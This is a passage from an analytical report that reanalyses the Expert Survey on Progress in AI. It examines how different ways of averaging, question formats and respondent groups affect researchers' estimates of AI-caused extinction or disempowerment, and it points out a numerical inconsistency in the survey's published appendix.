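Theorists have not settled which of these properties matters most. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that linear pooling may be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth, whereas geometric pooling can be justified on the second ground. Pettigrew starts instead from the premise that a good method should bring a group's probabilities as close as possible to the truth, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, compare each method with what an ideal reasoner would do on learning other people's opinions. They show that if everyone started from the same prior probabilities, geometric pooling can match the ideal reasoner, while linear pooling can do so only in trivial cases. ESPAI respondents have no known common prior, so the theorem does not settle which method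 suits their answers.

A more practical objection is that very small answers may not deserve this much influence. Mennen points out that one unreliable person can move a large average of probabilities only slightly, but can move an average of log odds as far as they like, because log odds have no limits. An extreme number also doesn't always reflect more knowledge. Someone who gives a particular sequence of 20 coin flips a chance of about one in a million is only saying that the coin is fair, while someone who gives it 10% is claiming to know something remarkable. Whether 0.01% or 30% is the bolder claim about AI and extinction depends on what probability a person with no special information should start from.

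The choice of average can change the headline estimate. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a Future Fund essay contest about AI, put the best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, a geometric mean of odds. Bates argued that "means are misleading" when someone multiplies several conditional probabilities and the uncertainty about them spans orders of magnitude. Critics answered that the headline should have been the arithmetic mean of the same estimates, 9.7%, about six times as high.

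### Which aggregates scored best

Forecasters can test ways of combining forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. The common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. The geometric mean of odds did better than both the mean and the median, and better still after extremising, which pushes the pooled forecast away from 50%.

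Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, relies on that study and on an analysis by Simon M of about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The Brier scores from Metaculus were as follows:

| Aggregate | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

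The geometric mean of odds performed best in both columns. But the gap between the columns is larger than any gap within them, and a weighted mean beat an unweighted geometric mean of odds. Sevilla concludes that weighting matters much more than the method of averaging. This finding helps little with ESPAI, because all the 2023 answers arrived within three weeks of one another and no respondent has a relevant track record.

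Part of the advantage of the geometric mean of odds may come from correcting for forecasters' caution. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averaged probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. Near 0% there is much more room to err upwards than downwards, so random errors raise the average. Forecasters also hold back because each knows only part of the evidence, and averaging preserves that caution even though the group as a whole knows more. The geometric mean of odds is usually further from 50% than the mean, so it tends to score better when a group is too cautious, whether or not its logic is sound.

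The first of those reasons applies directly to a median of 5%, and suggests that part of the gap between ESPAI's median and mean is error that could only go one way. The correction for the second reason, extremising, is harder to carry over. It raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, which worked on some of the Metaculus data, the panel's 5.3% becomes 1.3%. But that treats 50% as the natural starting point, and Satopää and Ungar define extremising as a move away from the average forecast one would expect before seeing any evidence. If that starting point were 1%, the same adjustment would raise the panel's figure to 11.7%. Extremising is therefore unusable for extinction unless the analyst is willing to supply the prior, which is again missing.

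Which aggregate looks best also depends on the scoring method. Neyman and Roughgarden show that each pooling method has a matching scoring rule. Suppose two experts give 10% and 50%, and a reader would otherwise pick one of them at random. Under the Brier score, the mean of 30% guarantees the largest improvement. Under the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes far more harshly, the geometric mean of odds, 25%, does. In practice, the geometric mean of odds has tended to do better under both scores.

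None of these tests involved anything like human extinction. The questions resolved within months or a few years, and the forecasters chose them, followed them and could revise their answers. Metaculus also accepted only forecasts between 1% and 99%, which ruled out the 0% answers that make the geometric mean of odds unusable in ESPAI. The scores are good evidence for giving weight to small probabilities when practised forecasters mean them, but little evidence for doing so when a researcher typed 0% into a survey form without much thought.

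### Three purposes

The median is the right summary of a typical researcher's view, because that summary doesn't need to behave like a forecast. The geometric mean of odds may be close to the median, as it is for the panel, but this depends on how the analyst interprets answers of zero and doesn't justify treating the geometric mean as the typical view.

Forming one's own probability is harder, and no aggregate is right for everyone. Sevilla recommends starting from the geometric mean of odds when people have given their considered overall views, using the mean when the figures come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and falling back on the median when there are badly calibrated outliers that one cannot remove. ESPAI answers fit all three descriptions to some extent. They are overall views, but much of the disagreement is probably about whether the basic argument for AI danger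 works, which is close to a choice between exclusive assumptions, and some of the answers are presumably careless.

A reader asked Sevilla about extinction forecasts that came from fitting different distributions to the same data and spanned many orders of magnitude. He thought the mean was more appropriate because it showed that the uncertainty was "dominated by the possibility of a fat tail", though he would still report the median beside it. Someone who knows nothing about AI risk except the survey, and has no view on which respondents are reliable, is in much the same position and has good reason to start near the mean. They could justify a lower figure if they had good grounds for thinking that the high answers were mostly careless, and a still lower one if they trusted the researchers who gave tiny probabilities. But they would have to bring these judgements about people and arguments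 from outside the survey.

The mean is the only one of these aggregates that gives the average of the panel members' own expected losses, where an expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the disaster would cost 1,000 units and a precaution costing 100 units would certainly prevent it. The members' expected losses run from 0 to 750 units and average 159, which matches the mean probability of 15.9%. On that basis the precaution is worth buying. The median gives an expected loss of only 50 units, so by that measure the precaution is not worth buying, and six of the ten members would vote against it. The mean is the right guide here because ignoring a high estimate that turns out to be correct leads to a much larger loss than ignoring a correct low one. Mennen makes the general point that decisions depend on probabilities and not on their logarithms, so the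 difference between 1% and 3% should matter more to a decision-maker than the difference between 0.01% and one in a billion.

This use of the mean still assumes that the panel members are equally credible. Anyone with good reasons for a different probability should multiply the loss by that probability instead. The expected loss must also be proportional to the probability. If two experts put the yearly risk of a collapse at 5% and 0.5%, their expected waits are 20 and 200 years, which average 110 years. The mean of their yearly risks, 2.75%, would imply a wait of only about 36 years. In such cases it is safer to calculate the quantity of interest for each expert and then average the results.

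### What ESPAI does with its timeline forecasts

AI Impacts uses different aggregates for its two best-known results. For timelines, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves. The forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 is therefore a linear pool of 1,714 people's answers. For extinction, the AI Impacts post announcing the results led with the median: "Median respondents put 5% or more on advanced AI leading to human extinction". Comparing the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 with the 5% chance of extinction therefore means comparing a mean with a median. If AI Impacts had also averaged the extinction answers, the headline figure for the any-cause question would have been 16.2%.

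The full results also give the mean. Each choice can be defended, because a timeline curve is meant as a forecast and the extinction headline describes what researchers think, but readers use both as forecasts.

Adamczewski's reanalysis shows how much the choice of method affects timeline estimates. He replaced the mean of the curves with their median, fitted the curves to match each respondent's figures exactly, and merged the HLMI question with a nearly identical one about the automation of all occupations, which respondents expect much later. He did not reanalyze the extinction questions. The table compares his result with the earlier ones, which he recalculated by the original method.

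| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging the questions accounts for some of the change, so the rows do not isolate the effect of the median. Adamczewski also compared the two aggregates on the same question. For every milestone he plotted, the median is below the mean in the early years, when most people think the milestone unlikely, and above it in the later years. The median curve is therefore steeper and suggests more certainty about the date. The cause is the same skew that appears in the extinction answers. For example, respondents' median estimate of the chance that machines could do every occupation within 20 years was 2%, while the mean was 12.3%.

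He rated the numerical impact of switching to the median as high, but his confidence that the switch was an improvement as "very low". He wrote that the arithmetic mean was also a reasonable option. He preferred the median because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability. He had firmer views on how to fit the curves, but that choice made almost no difference to the result.

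He had "very high" confidence in only one change, showing how far respondents disagree. He shaded the middle half of the individual curves around the combined one, and suggested saying that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and the middle half of experts give it anywhere from 1% to 60%. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends his report, and the organisation plans to use his code for later surveys. The same wording would work for extinction. On the any-cause question, the median researcher gave 5%, and the middle half of the answers probably ranged from roughly 1% to 20%.

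## Whether the stated percentages measure belief

Every calculation so far assumes that researchers who typed 5% or 50% actually hold that probability. The mean depends heavily on this assumption, because answers of 10% or more account for at least four-fifths of the mean. One test is to compare answers to the general question about HLMI with answers to the direct questions about an extinction-level outcome, since nearly all respondents in 2023 answered both kinds.

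Respondents gave a mean of 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes. The mean across the three direct questions, which asked for a single probability, was 16.6% (calculated for this report). This is nearly twice as high, although largely the same people answered both kinds of question.

This hardly shows in the medians, which are all 5% or 10%, and Grace and colleagues call the answers "mostly consistent". They suggest that most respondents who thought of an extremely bad outcome on the general question were thinking of extinction or disempowerment, but the means fit that interpretation less well.

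Most of the gap comes from how high the high answers were. The share of respondents at 10% or more was 38% on the general question and 47% on the any-cause question. That increase alone would add at most about two points to the mean, but the means differ by seven. The high-estimate minority accounts for most of the rest, with an average answer of between 14% and 21% on the general question and around 30% on the any-cause question. (These are calculations from the published figures.)

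### Why the direct questions drew higher answers

Skipped questions explain almost none of the difference. Respondents could not skip the general question, which received 67 more answers than the direct ones. If all 67 missing answers had been 0%, the mean of the direct answers would be 16.1% instead of 16.6%.

The condition that HLMI will exist should have raised the general answers, but they were lower. A respondent might give extinction a 9% chance if HLMI arrives and think HLMI is 90% likely to arrive eventually. Futures with HLMI then contribute 8.1 points of risk (0.9 × 9). To reach 16.2% on the any-cause question, the respondent needs another 8.1 points from the 10% of futures without HLMI. They would have to see an 81% chance of an extinction-level outcome from AI in futures where it never becomes able to do every human job, which hardly anyone can believe.

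The requirement that answers total 100% is a more likely cause of the lower figure. A respondent with a general sense of foreboding could express some of it by giving points to "on balance bad", which received 18% on average, and reserve the last category for catastrophe. A direct question offers only one answer in which to express all of it. Dividing 100% also makes people consider how AI could go well, and every point they give to a good outcome leaves one less for the disaster. A habit of splitting points evenly cannot explain the lower figure, because it would have given each outcome 20%.

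The added words about disempowerment could raise the answers even if respondents make no error. A researcher who expects AI systems to take permanent control of the world and run it kindly might count that outcome as "permanent and severe disempowerment" on a direct question but as "on balance good" on the general one.

The order of the questions may matter too. According to AI Impacts, the general question came early and the direct question at the end. Some of the questions in between, on other subjects, may have brought dangers to mind. Because the format, wording and position changed together, we can't tell from the published results how much each contributed. AI Impacts could separate them by giving the two formats to random groups at the same point in the survey.

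The survey assigned the three direct questions at random, so differences between their results come from wording or chance. Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and the share of respondents answering 10% or more from 47% to 41%. Lower answers make sense because the risk over a century cannot exceed the risk over all time. The fall in the share is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance.

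The loss-of-control question, which a different random group answered, had a higher median than the any-cause question even though it was narrower. Its vivid wording may be one reason, but people who saw the any-cause question may also have overlooked dangers that a mention of control would have brought to mind. If so, the any-cause mean of 16.2% is too low.

Question format had an even larger effect on ESPAI's timeline forecasts. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would be until HLMI became 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half how likely HLMI was within set numbers of years. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that if seemingly unimportant changes affect answers this much, even aggregate answers may not be an accurate guide.

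The timeline questions also give a rough idea of how many people misread a question or rushed it, because each asks for three linked numbers. About 200 of 2,752 respondents (7%) at least once gave probabilities that fell as the deadline got later. Those answers are inconsistent, since anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. A single probability of extinction can't be checked this way, and the team discarded only two answers, for being below 0% or above 100%. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people explain aloud, as they took the survey, what they thought each one meant. That makes widespread misunderstanding less likely, but doesn't show how much thought later respondents gave to their figures.

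### An experiment with examples of rare events

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger format effect in a public survey of 912 college graduates. The paper also reported the results of a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) estimated the chances of various global disasters.

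The graduates first estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers showed respondents ten known probabilities, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning during one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

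| Median estimate, by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples | Factor between them (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, but the one for AI fell by only two percentage points. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that the better measure for comparing forecasts of small risks depends on the use. The ratio matters for calculating expected damage, while someone trying to keep a risk below 1% or 5% has more reason to look at percentage points. In an expected-damage calculation, a precaution that looked worthwhile at 2% would have to cost 600,000 times less to be worthwhile at 1 in 30 million.

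The researchers changed both the examples and the answer format, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Readers disagreed about this in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One suspected the examples, several of which were extremely unlikely events. Another thought the format alone might be enough, because people usually see percentages for things like elections, where the chances lie between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" for things like lotteries. A third proposed testing this by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group common examples in "1 in X" form, such as a "1 in 6" chance of a die landing on 5.

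Both formats can affect people's answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages become awkward below 1%, where they need decimals. It also warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because readers may take the larger X for the larger risk and judge 1 in 700 more likely than 1 in 500. In the experiment, people who made that mistake could have typed a larger X to express more concern.

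The lower estimates are not clearly more accurate. If the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1 in 15 million, and the yearly risk stayed the same afterward, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, by this report's calculation. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, without the added risk of nuclear weapons. Many of the graduates probably had no particular number in mind, only a feeling that extinction was possible but unlikely, and chose a figure that looked small on the scale they were given.

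### AI Impacts' reply

If machine learning researchers did the same, an ESPAI answer of 5% might mean only "unlikely". Grace gives several reasons to doubt this in the AI Impacts FAQ.

Her first point is that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. This is a good answer to the idea that respondents were rounding, but the college graduates weren't rounding either. Their medians were 2% and 5% in the percentage format, when 0% or 1% was just as easy to write, and a sample of the same people later gave chances of less than one in ten million. The experiment is evidence that people can answer 5% without firmly believing that the risk is anywhere near that high.

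Grace's second argument, which draws on the rest of the distribution, is stronger. If 5% really means less than 1%, she asks, does 10% mean less than 2%, and what does 50% mean? It would be strange if many researchers believed the risk was above 10% while hardly any believed it was around 5%. It is also hard to read 30% or 70% as a way of writing "extremely unlikely". This argument is a much better reason to take the high answers at face value than the low ones, since a researcher who wrote 3% or 5% might well have written 1 in 10,000 on another form.

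The mean would therefore hold up better than the median against this problem. If every any-cause answer below 10% stood for a chance close to zero, the median would also be close to zero, but the mean would still be at least 13.4%. If the same were true of every answer up to the 75th percentile, about 20%, the mean would be between about 8% and 14%. Both results are calculated from the published figures under deliberately severe assumptions. The usual advice to trust the median when answers are unreliable fails here because the doubtful answers are the ones in the middle.

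Grace also notes that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues make a similar point about the quantitative training of ESPAI's respondents. A critic replied to the employee that even a much weaker effect could still lower answers by three or four orders of magnitude. No one in the exchange had tested the effect on experts. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a later post about the tournament,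 lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the topics for further research.

Her last argument is that people who have thought a lot about AI's social impacts have had more chances to compare the danger with other unlikely events. If such comparisons lowered people's estimates, theirs should be lower, but they are similar or somewhat higher. As Grace and colleagues concede, though, these people may have started thinking about the subject because they were already worried. They may also have read about AI for years without comparing its risk with that of unlikely events such as lightning strikes.

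Some of ESPAI's other questions don't involve numerical probabilities, so none of this affects them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% of those asked said this argument pointed to a "very important problem" or one of the most important in the field. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" due to misunderstandings of AI research. These answers suggest that many researchers take the subject seriously, but they can't show whether the risk is nearer 5% or 0.05%.

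### When 50% means "I don't know"

Some high answers may not be probability estimates. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking, and noticed suspiciously many answers of 50%. Their two studies traced this to forms that let people write any number. Some people apparently wrote 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying they had no idea. The surplus vanished when the form offered a scale with explicit options.

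Later work treats the surplus of 50% answers as a general weakness of such questions. *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability* (Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2000) examines what makes the surplus larger or smaller, and *What Number is “Fifty-Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) examines how analysts might redistribute the excess answers. *What can we learn from the fifties?*, which deals with the use of people's expectations in economic models, says more cautiously that some of the 50s are probably uninformative.

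ESPAI's direct questions use the open format that produced the surplus of 50% answers. It is less certain that machine learning researchers say 50% when they don't know the chances. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each figure was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. They expected "don't know" to accompany 50% more often than other answers, especially among people with little education or poor numeracy. If they were right, researchers should use 50% this way less often. But anyone has more reason to be unsure about human extinction than about their own chances over the next ten years.

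High figures other than 50% can also fail to reflect what respondents believe. According to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, an online post, many members of the public gave a probability of extinction when asked, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk at all.

The effect on ESPAI's mean depends on how many of the 50s are of this kind. Let f be the fraction of all respondents to the any-cause question who wrote 50% but meant that they didn't know. Leaving them out gives:

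mean of the others = (16.2 − 50f) ÷ (1 − f)

The next table applies this to three assumed fractions of the high-estimate minority, who make up 47% of respondents. It also shows what the mean would be if the same people had written 5%. All figures below the first row are hypothetical.

| High-estimate minority who wrote 50% for "don't know" | As a share of all respondents | Mean without them | Mean if they had written 5% | Share at 10% or more without them |
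|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 47% |
| One in ten | 4.7% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 44% |
| One in five | 9.4% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 42% |
| One in three | 15.7% | 9.9% | 9.2% | 37% |

The last row is close to the most extreme case the published figures allow. Only about a fifth of respondents gave answers between roughly 20% and 70%, so at most about a fifth can have written 50%. Even if all of them wrote 50% without believing it, the mean of the remaining answers would be about 7.8%.

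The last row is also close to the general question's mean of 9%. Respondents had less reason to write a reflexive 50% on the general question, because they had to fit four other outcomes into the remaining half. Uninformative 50s could thus explain the whole gap between the two formats, but only if about a third of the high-estimate minority wrote them. Anyone can count the 50s in the anonymised answers AI Impacts has published, but finding out what respondents meant by them would take a follow-up question like the one Bruine de Bruin and Carman used.

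### Extinction or disempowerment

Even a careful answer may refer to something other than extinction. The direct questions also cover disempowerment, and Grace lists the unknown split between the two among the survey's main limitations. She thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total, partly because in her experience AI researchers often worry more about other things.

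The distinction between extinction and disempowerment doesn't matter for many purposes, since either would end humanity's control over its future. Grace points out that it matters more when people shorten the result to "risk of extinction", because the two words may suggest different causes. Extinction calls to mind an engineered virus or a war, while disempowerment could happen gradually as people hand over more decisions to machines. A government that prepared only for extinction might do little to prevent disempowerment.

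The wording can also make researchers look more divided than they are. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of literal extinction at 2%, and the chance that AI permanently takes over most important decisions while people live on in comfort at 30%. If only one of them regards the second outcome as "similarly severe", that researcher answers 32% and the other answers 2%. They gave both outcomes the same probabilities, but only one of them belongs to the high-estimate minority, and the mean of their answers is 17%. ESPAI's results do not show how much of the upper tail comes from such differences. AI Impacts could find out by asking for the two probabilities separately.

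## Who gives the high estimates

The high estimates could also come mainly from AI safety researchers, some of whom are in the ESPAI sample. This could happen if they were much keener than their colleagues to take part, and the survey would then show little about how far concern extends beyond them.

Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that safety researchers probably do take part more often than others, since many of them know the survey and are enthusiastic about it. She adds that a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But she argues that there are too few safety researchers to have much effect on the results.

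### A ceiling on the community's share

Grace estimates how many respondents belong to the community working to reduce existential risk from AI, using a question about how much thought respondents had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The five options ranged from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine"), which 10.3% chose in 2023. Anyone whose job is to reduce this risk would very probably call the subject a particular interest, so Grace treats 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the community's share of respondents.

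The true share is probably lower, because "a great deal" also covers people who have followed the subject for years without becoming alarmed. But it could also exceed this limit, because a safety researcher who works on narrow technical problems might have chosen only "a lot", a much bigger category that the survey described as having thought enough to hold views of one's own. Grace and colleagues count 1,113 people in the top two categories together, or about 41% of everyone who answered the general question.

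The table shows the share of each group of high answers that must have come from other researchers, even if all of the 10.3% belong to the community and gave high estimates. The last column is this report's own calculation. AI Impacts assigned the direct questions at random, so about 10.3% of the people who answered each one should fall in the top category.

| Question and cut-off | Respondents at or above it | Smallest possible share from outside the 10.3% |
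|---|---|---|
| General, 10% | 38% | 73% |
| Within 100 years, 10% | 41% | 75% |
| Any cause, 10% | 47% | 78% |
| Loss of control, 10% | 51% | 80% |
| Within 100 years, about 20% | 25% | 59% |
| General, 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Any cause, 70% | 5% | 0% |

With the cut-off for a high answer set at 10%, at least seven in ten high answers came from outside the community. The community would have to make up 23.5% of respondents to supply half of the high answers on the any-cause question, which is more than twice the upper bound on its share. Most high answers also came from outside the community at the stricter cut-off of about 20%.

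The argument fails for the highest estimates. Only one respondent in twenty put the any-cause risk at 70% or more, and all of them could have come from the AI safety community. The survey is therefore compatible with a field in which nearly everyone who thinks disaster is likely works on AI safety, while many of their colleagues give it a 10% or 20% chance.

The ceiling also limits how far the community could have distorted the headline figures. Even if the 10.3% gave the highest answers, removing them would leave the median for the general question at 5%, because the answer now at about the 45th percentile is also 5%. The mean for the any-cause question would fall from 16.2% to no less than about 8%. Both results are calculated from the published figures.

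### Researchers who had thought little about the subject

Grace has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the ceiling. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey out of interest in the subject. They are also less likely to recognise the survey or its authors and guess what it will ask. Respondents who had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought had a median of 5% on the direct questions, the same as the whole sample, so the headline figure would not have changed if AI Impacts had surveyed only them.

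The respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%, which is nearly twice as high, but the gap looks bigger than it is because answers cluster on round numbers. A median of 9% means that at most half of this group answered 10% or more, compared with about 47% of all respondents to the direct questions. Even if exactly half of this group answered 10% or more, about 44% of everyone else must have done so too. This calculation uses the group size of 1,113 and assumes that the 9% covers all three direct questions together. It suggests that high estimates are almost as common among researchers who have not thought a lot about the subject as among those who have.

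### A conflict in the published results

Another result in the same appendix points the other way. Grace and colleagues report that, on the general question, 71% of the 1,113 respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it. If these figures are right, more than three-quarters of the high-estimate minority on that question (about 790 of roughly 1,020 people) had thought a lot about the subject.

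The appendix also gives medians for respondents who had "thought more" and "thought less", and both medians for an extremely bad outcome are 5%. These medians and the 71% figure cannot both be right for the same people answering the same question, because if 71% of a group answer more than 10%, the group's median must also be more than 10%. The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict in the same way.

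| Outcome | Group | Share giving more than 10% | Median this implies | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | Thought more | 71% | Above 10% | 5% |
| Extremely bad | Thought less | 34% | 10% or less | 5% |
| Extremely good | Thought more | 41% | 10% or less | 15% |
| Extremely good | Thought less | 68% | Above 10% | 10% |

Only the second row is consistent. The groups may have been drawn differently for the medians, perhaps by counting people who had given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought among those who had thought more. But this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the shares also conflict with the overall count. Of the 2,704 people who answered the general question, about 1,020 gave 10% or more. The two groups in the table of shares already account for about 1,000 of them (71% of 1,113 plus 34% of 621). That leaves only about 20 high answers among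 the roughly 970 people in the middle category, or 2%, which makes no sense when the groups on either side are at 34% and 71%.

The shares therefore conflict with both the medians and the survey's overall result, so the mistake is more likely to be in the shares. A simple mix-up of the two groups wouldn't explain it. Swapping them would reconcile the figures for extremely good outcomes, but 71% would then belong to the people who had thought less, whose published median is also 5%.

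The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has the same conflicting figures in the same two places, so the mistake is not a journal misprint. It remained after peer review, in the October 2025 version. A recount of the anonymised answers from AI Impacts should show which figures are wrong.

The preprint uses the doubtful shares to argue that seeing examples of rare events would not lead respondents to give "radically lower numbers", as it did with the college graduates. Grace later wrote in the FAQ that those who had thought more give "similar and somewhat higher numbers", which fits the medians but hardly fits a rise from 34% to 71%. The medians alone can still support the argument, since this group did not give lower answers on either kind of question.

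It is safer to set the 71% and the 34% aside until someone corrects the appendix. The medians are compatible with the overall results, and they show no difference between the groups on the general question and a modest one on the direct questions. They also limit how many of the high estimates can have come from the 1,113 respondents who had given the subject more than a moderate amount of thought. If the median for these respondents on the general question was 5%, at most half of them gave 10% or more. They would then make up at most about 54% of the high-estimate minority, and at least 46% would be respondents who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought or less (again a calculation from the published figures).

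### Region, employer, gender and seniority

The clearest demographic difference is between regions. On the direct questions, the median was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe and North America. The Asian group is also the largest, with 624 (39%) of the 1,609 people whose region the paper reports for the question on when HLMI will arrive. At least half of the Asian group must have answered 10% or more. If the regional mix was the same for the extinction questions, this group therefore made up at least two-fifths of the high-estimate minority (calculated here).

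Grace expects people who studied in the United States to be more likely to recognise AI Impacts than people who studied in Asia or Europe, yet the North American median was half the Asian one. This counts against the idea that the survey mostly attracted people who knew and shared its authors' concerns.

On the general question, the Asian graduates were more hopeful than the North Americans. They gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%), a lower one to an outcome that is bad on balance (10% against 15%), and the same one to an extremely bad outcome (5%). They also expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than respondents from other regions. Grace and colleagues do not explain why a group that is more hopeful overall gives higher estimates of extinction. Part of the gap may again be due to heaping.

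Researchers in academia and industry gave almost the same estimates, with a median of 5% in both groups on the general question and on the direct ones. Those in industry were slightly more hopeful, with a median of 30% for an outcome that is good on balance, compared with 25% in academia.

Women tended to give lower probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The paper gives no figures for this difference, but it can't have affected the totals much, because only about one in ten researchers in the sample was a woman. Even if no woman had answered 10% or more on the direct questions, the share of men who did would be about 52%, compared with 47% for the whole sample (calculated here).

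AI Impacts reports the share of respondents at each level of seniority who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This cut-off is lower than the one that defines the high-estimate minority.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
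| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect. This fits the results for citations, since even the most cited researchers were within two points of the whole sample, but it fits the results for experience less well. The share who put the risk at 5% or more falls steadily with time in the field and is almost ten points below average among people with at least 20 years in it. That group is presumably small, though AI Impacts does not give its size, so chance may explain some of the drop. Still, nearly half of the group put the risk at 5% or more, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only newcomers take it seriously.

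### Does thinking raise estimates, or does worry prompt thinking?

If researchers who have thought more about AI's social impacts do give somewhat higher estimates, thinking may have persuaded them that the risk is larger than it first seems, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues mention both explanations and do not choose between them.

If thinking about AI risk raises researchers' estimates, the field's median of 5% partly reflects inattention and should rise as more of them examine the subject. If worry prompts the thinking instead, the higher estimates from those who have thought most about the risk show only who became interested in it. Even if thinking does raise estimates, the higher ones wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Grace and colleagues presume that thinking about a topic improves predictions, but a researcher who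 reads up on AI risk may mostly read work by people who are already alarmed.

Surveying the same researchers over time would help to show whether thinking about extinction risk raises their estimates or worry prompts them to think about it. In the first case, researchers who begin with low estimates should raise them after giving the subject more attention. In the second, researchers who begin with high estimates should report more thought in later waves, while their estimates stay much the same. In 2022, AI Impacts recontacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019 and asked them some of the same questions, but its summary of the 2022 wave includes no results from this panel.

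Between the two most recent published waves, in the summer of 2022 and October 2023, ChatGPT and the open letters about AI's dangers gave researchers many new occasions to think about the subject. If thinking about it raised estimates substantially, the answers should have gone up, but the mean for the any-cause question barely moved and the mean for the general question fell. This is only mild evidence against a strong effect, because the two waves surveyed different people and nobody knows how much more thought the second group had given to the subject.

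### What AI researchers know about the arguments

An experiment could test the first explanation directly by giving arguments about AI risk to people chosen at random. Field (2025) tried this on a small scale in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme that Field was taking part in. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

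Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again. The survey software picked each person's passage at random from four:

- a summary by Stuart Russell of the worry that AI will pursue the wrong goals
- an essay by the technologist Bill Joy on the dangers of other new technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
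- a WIRED article about AI that avoids the subject of catastrophe, as a baseline

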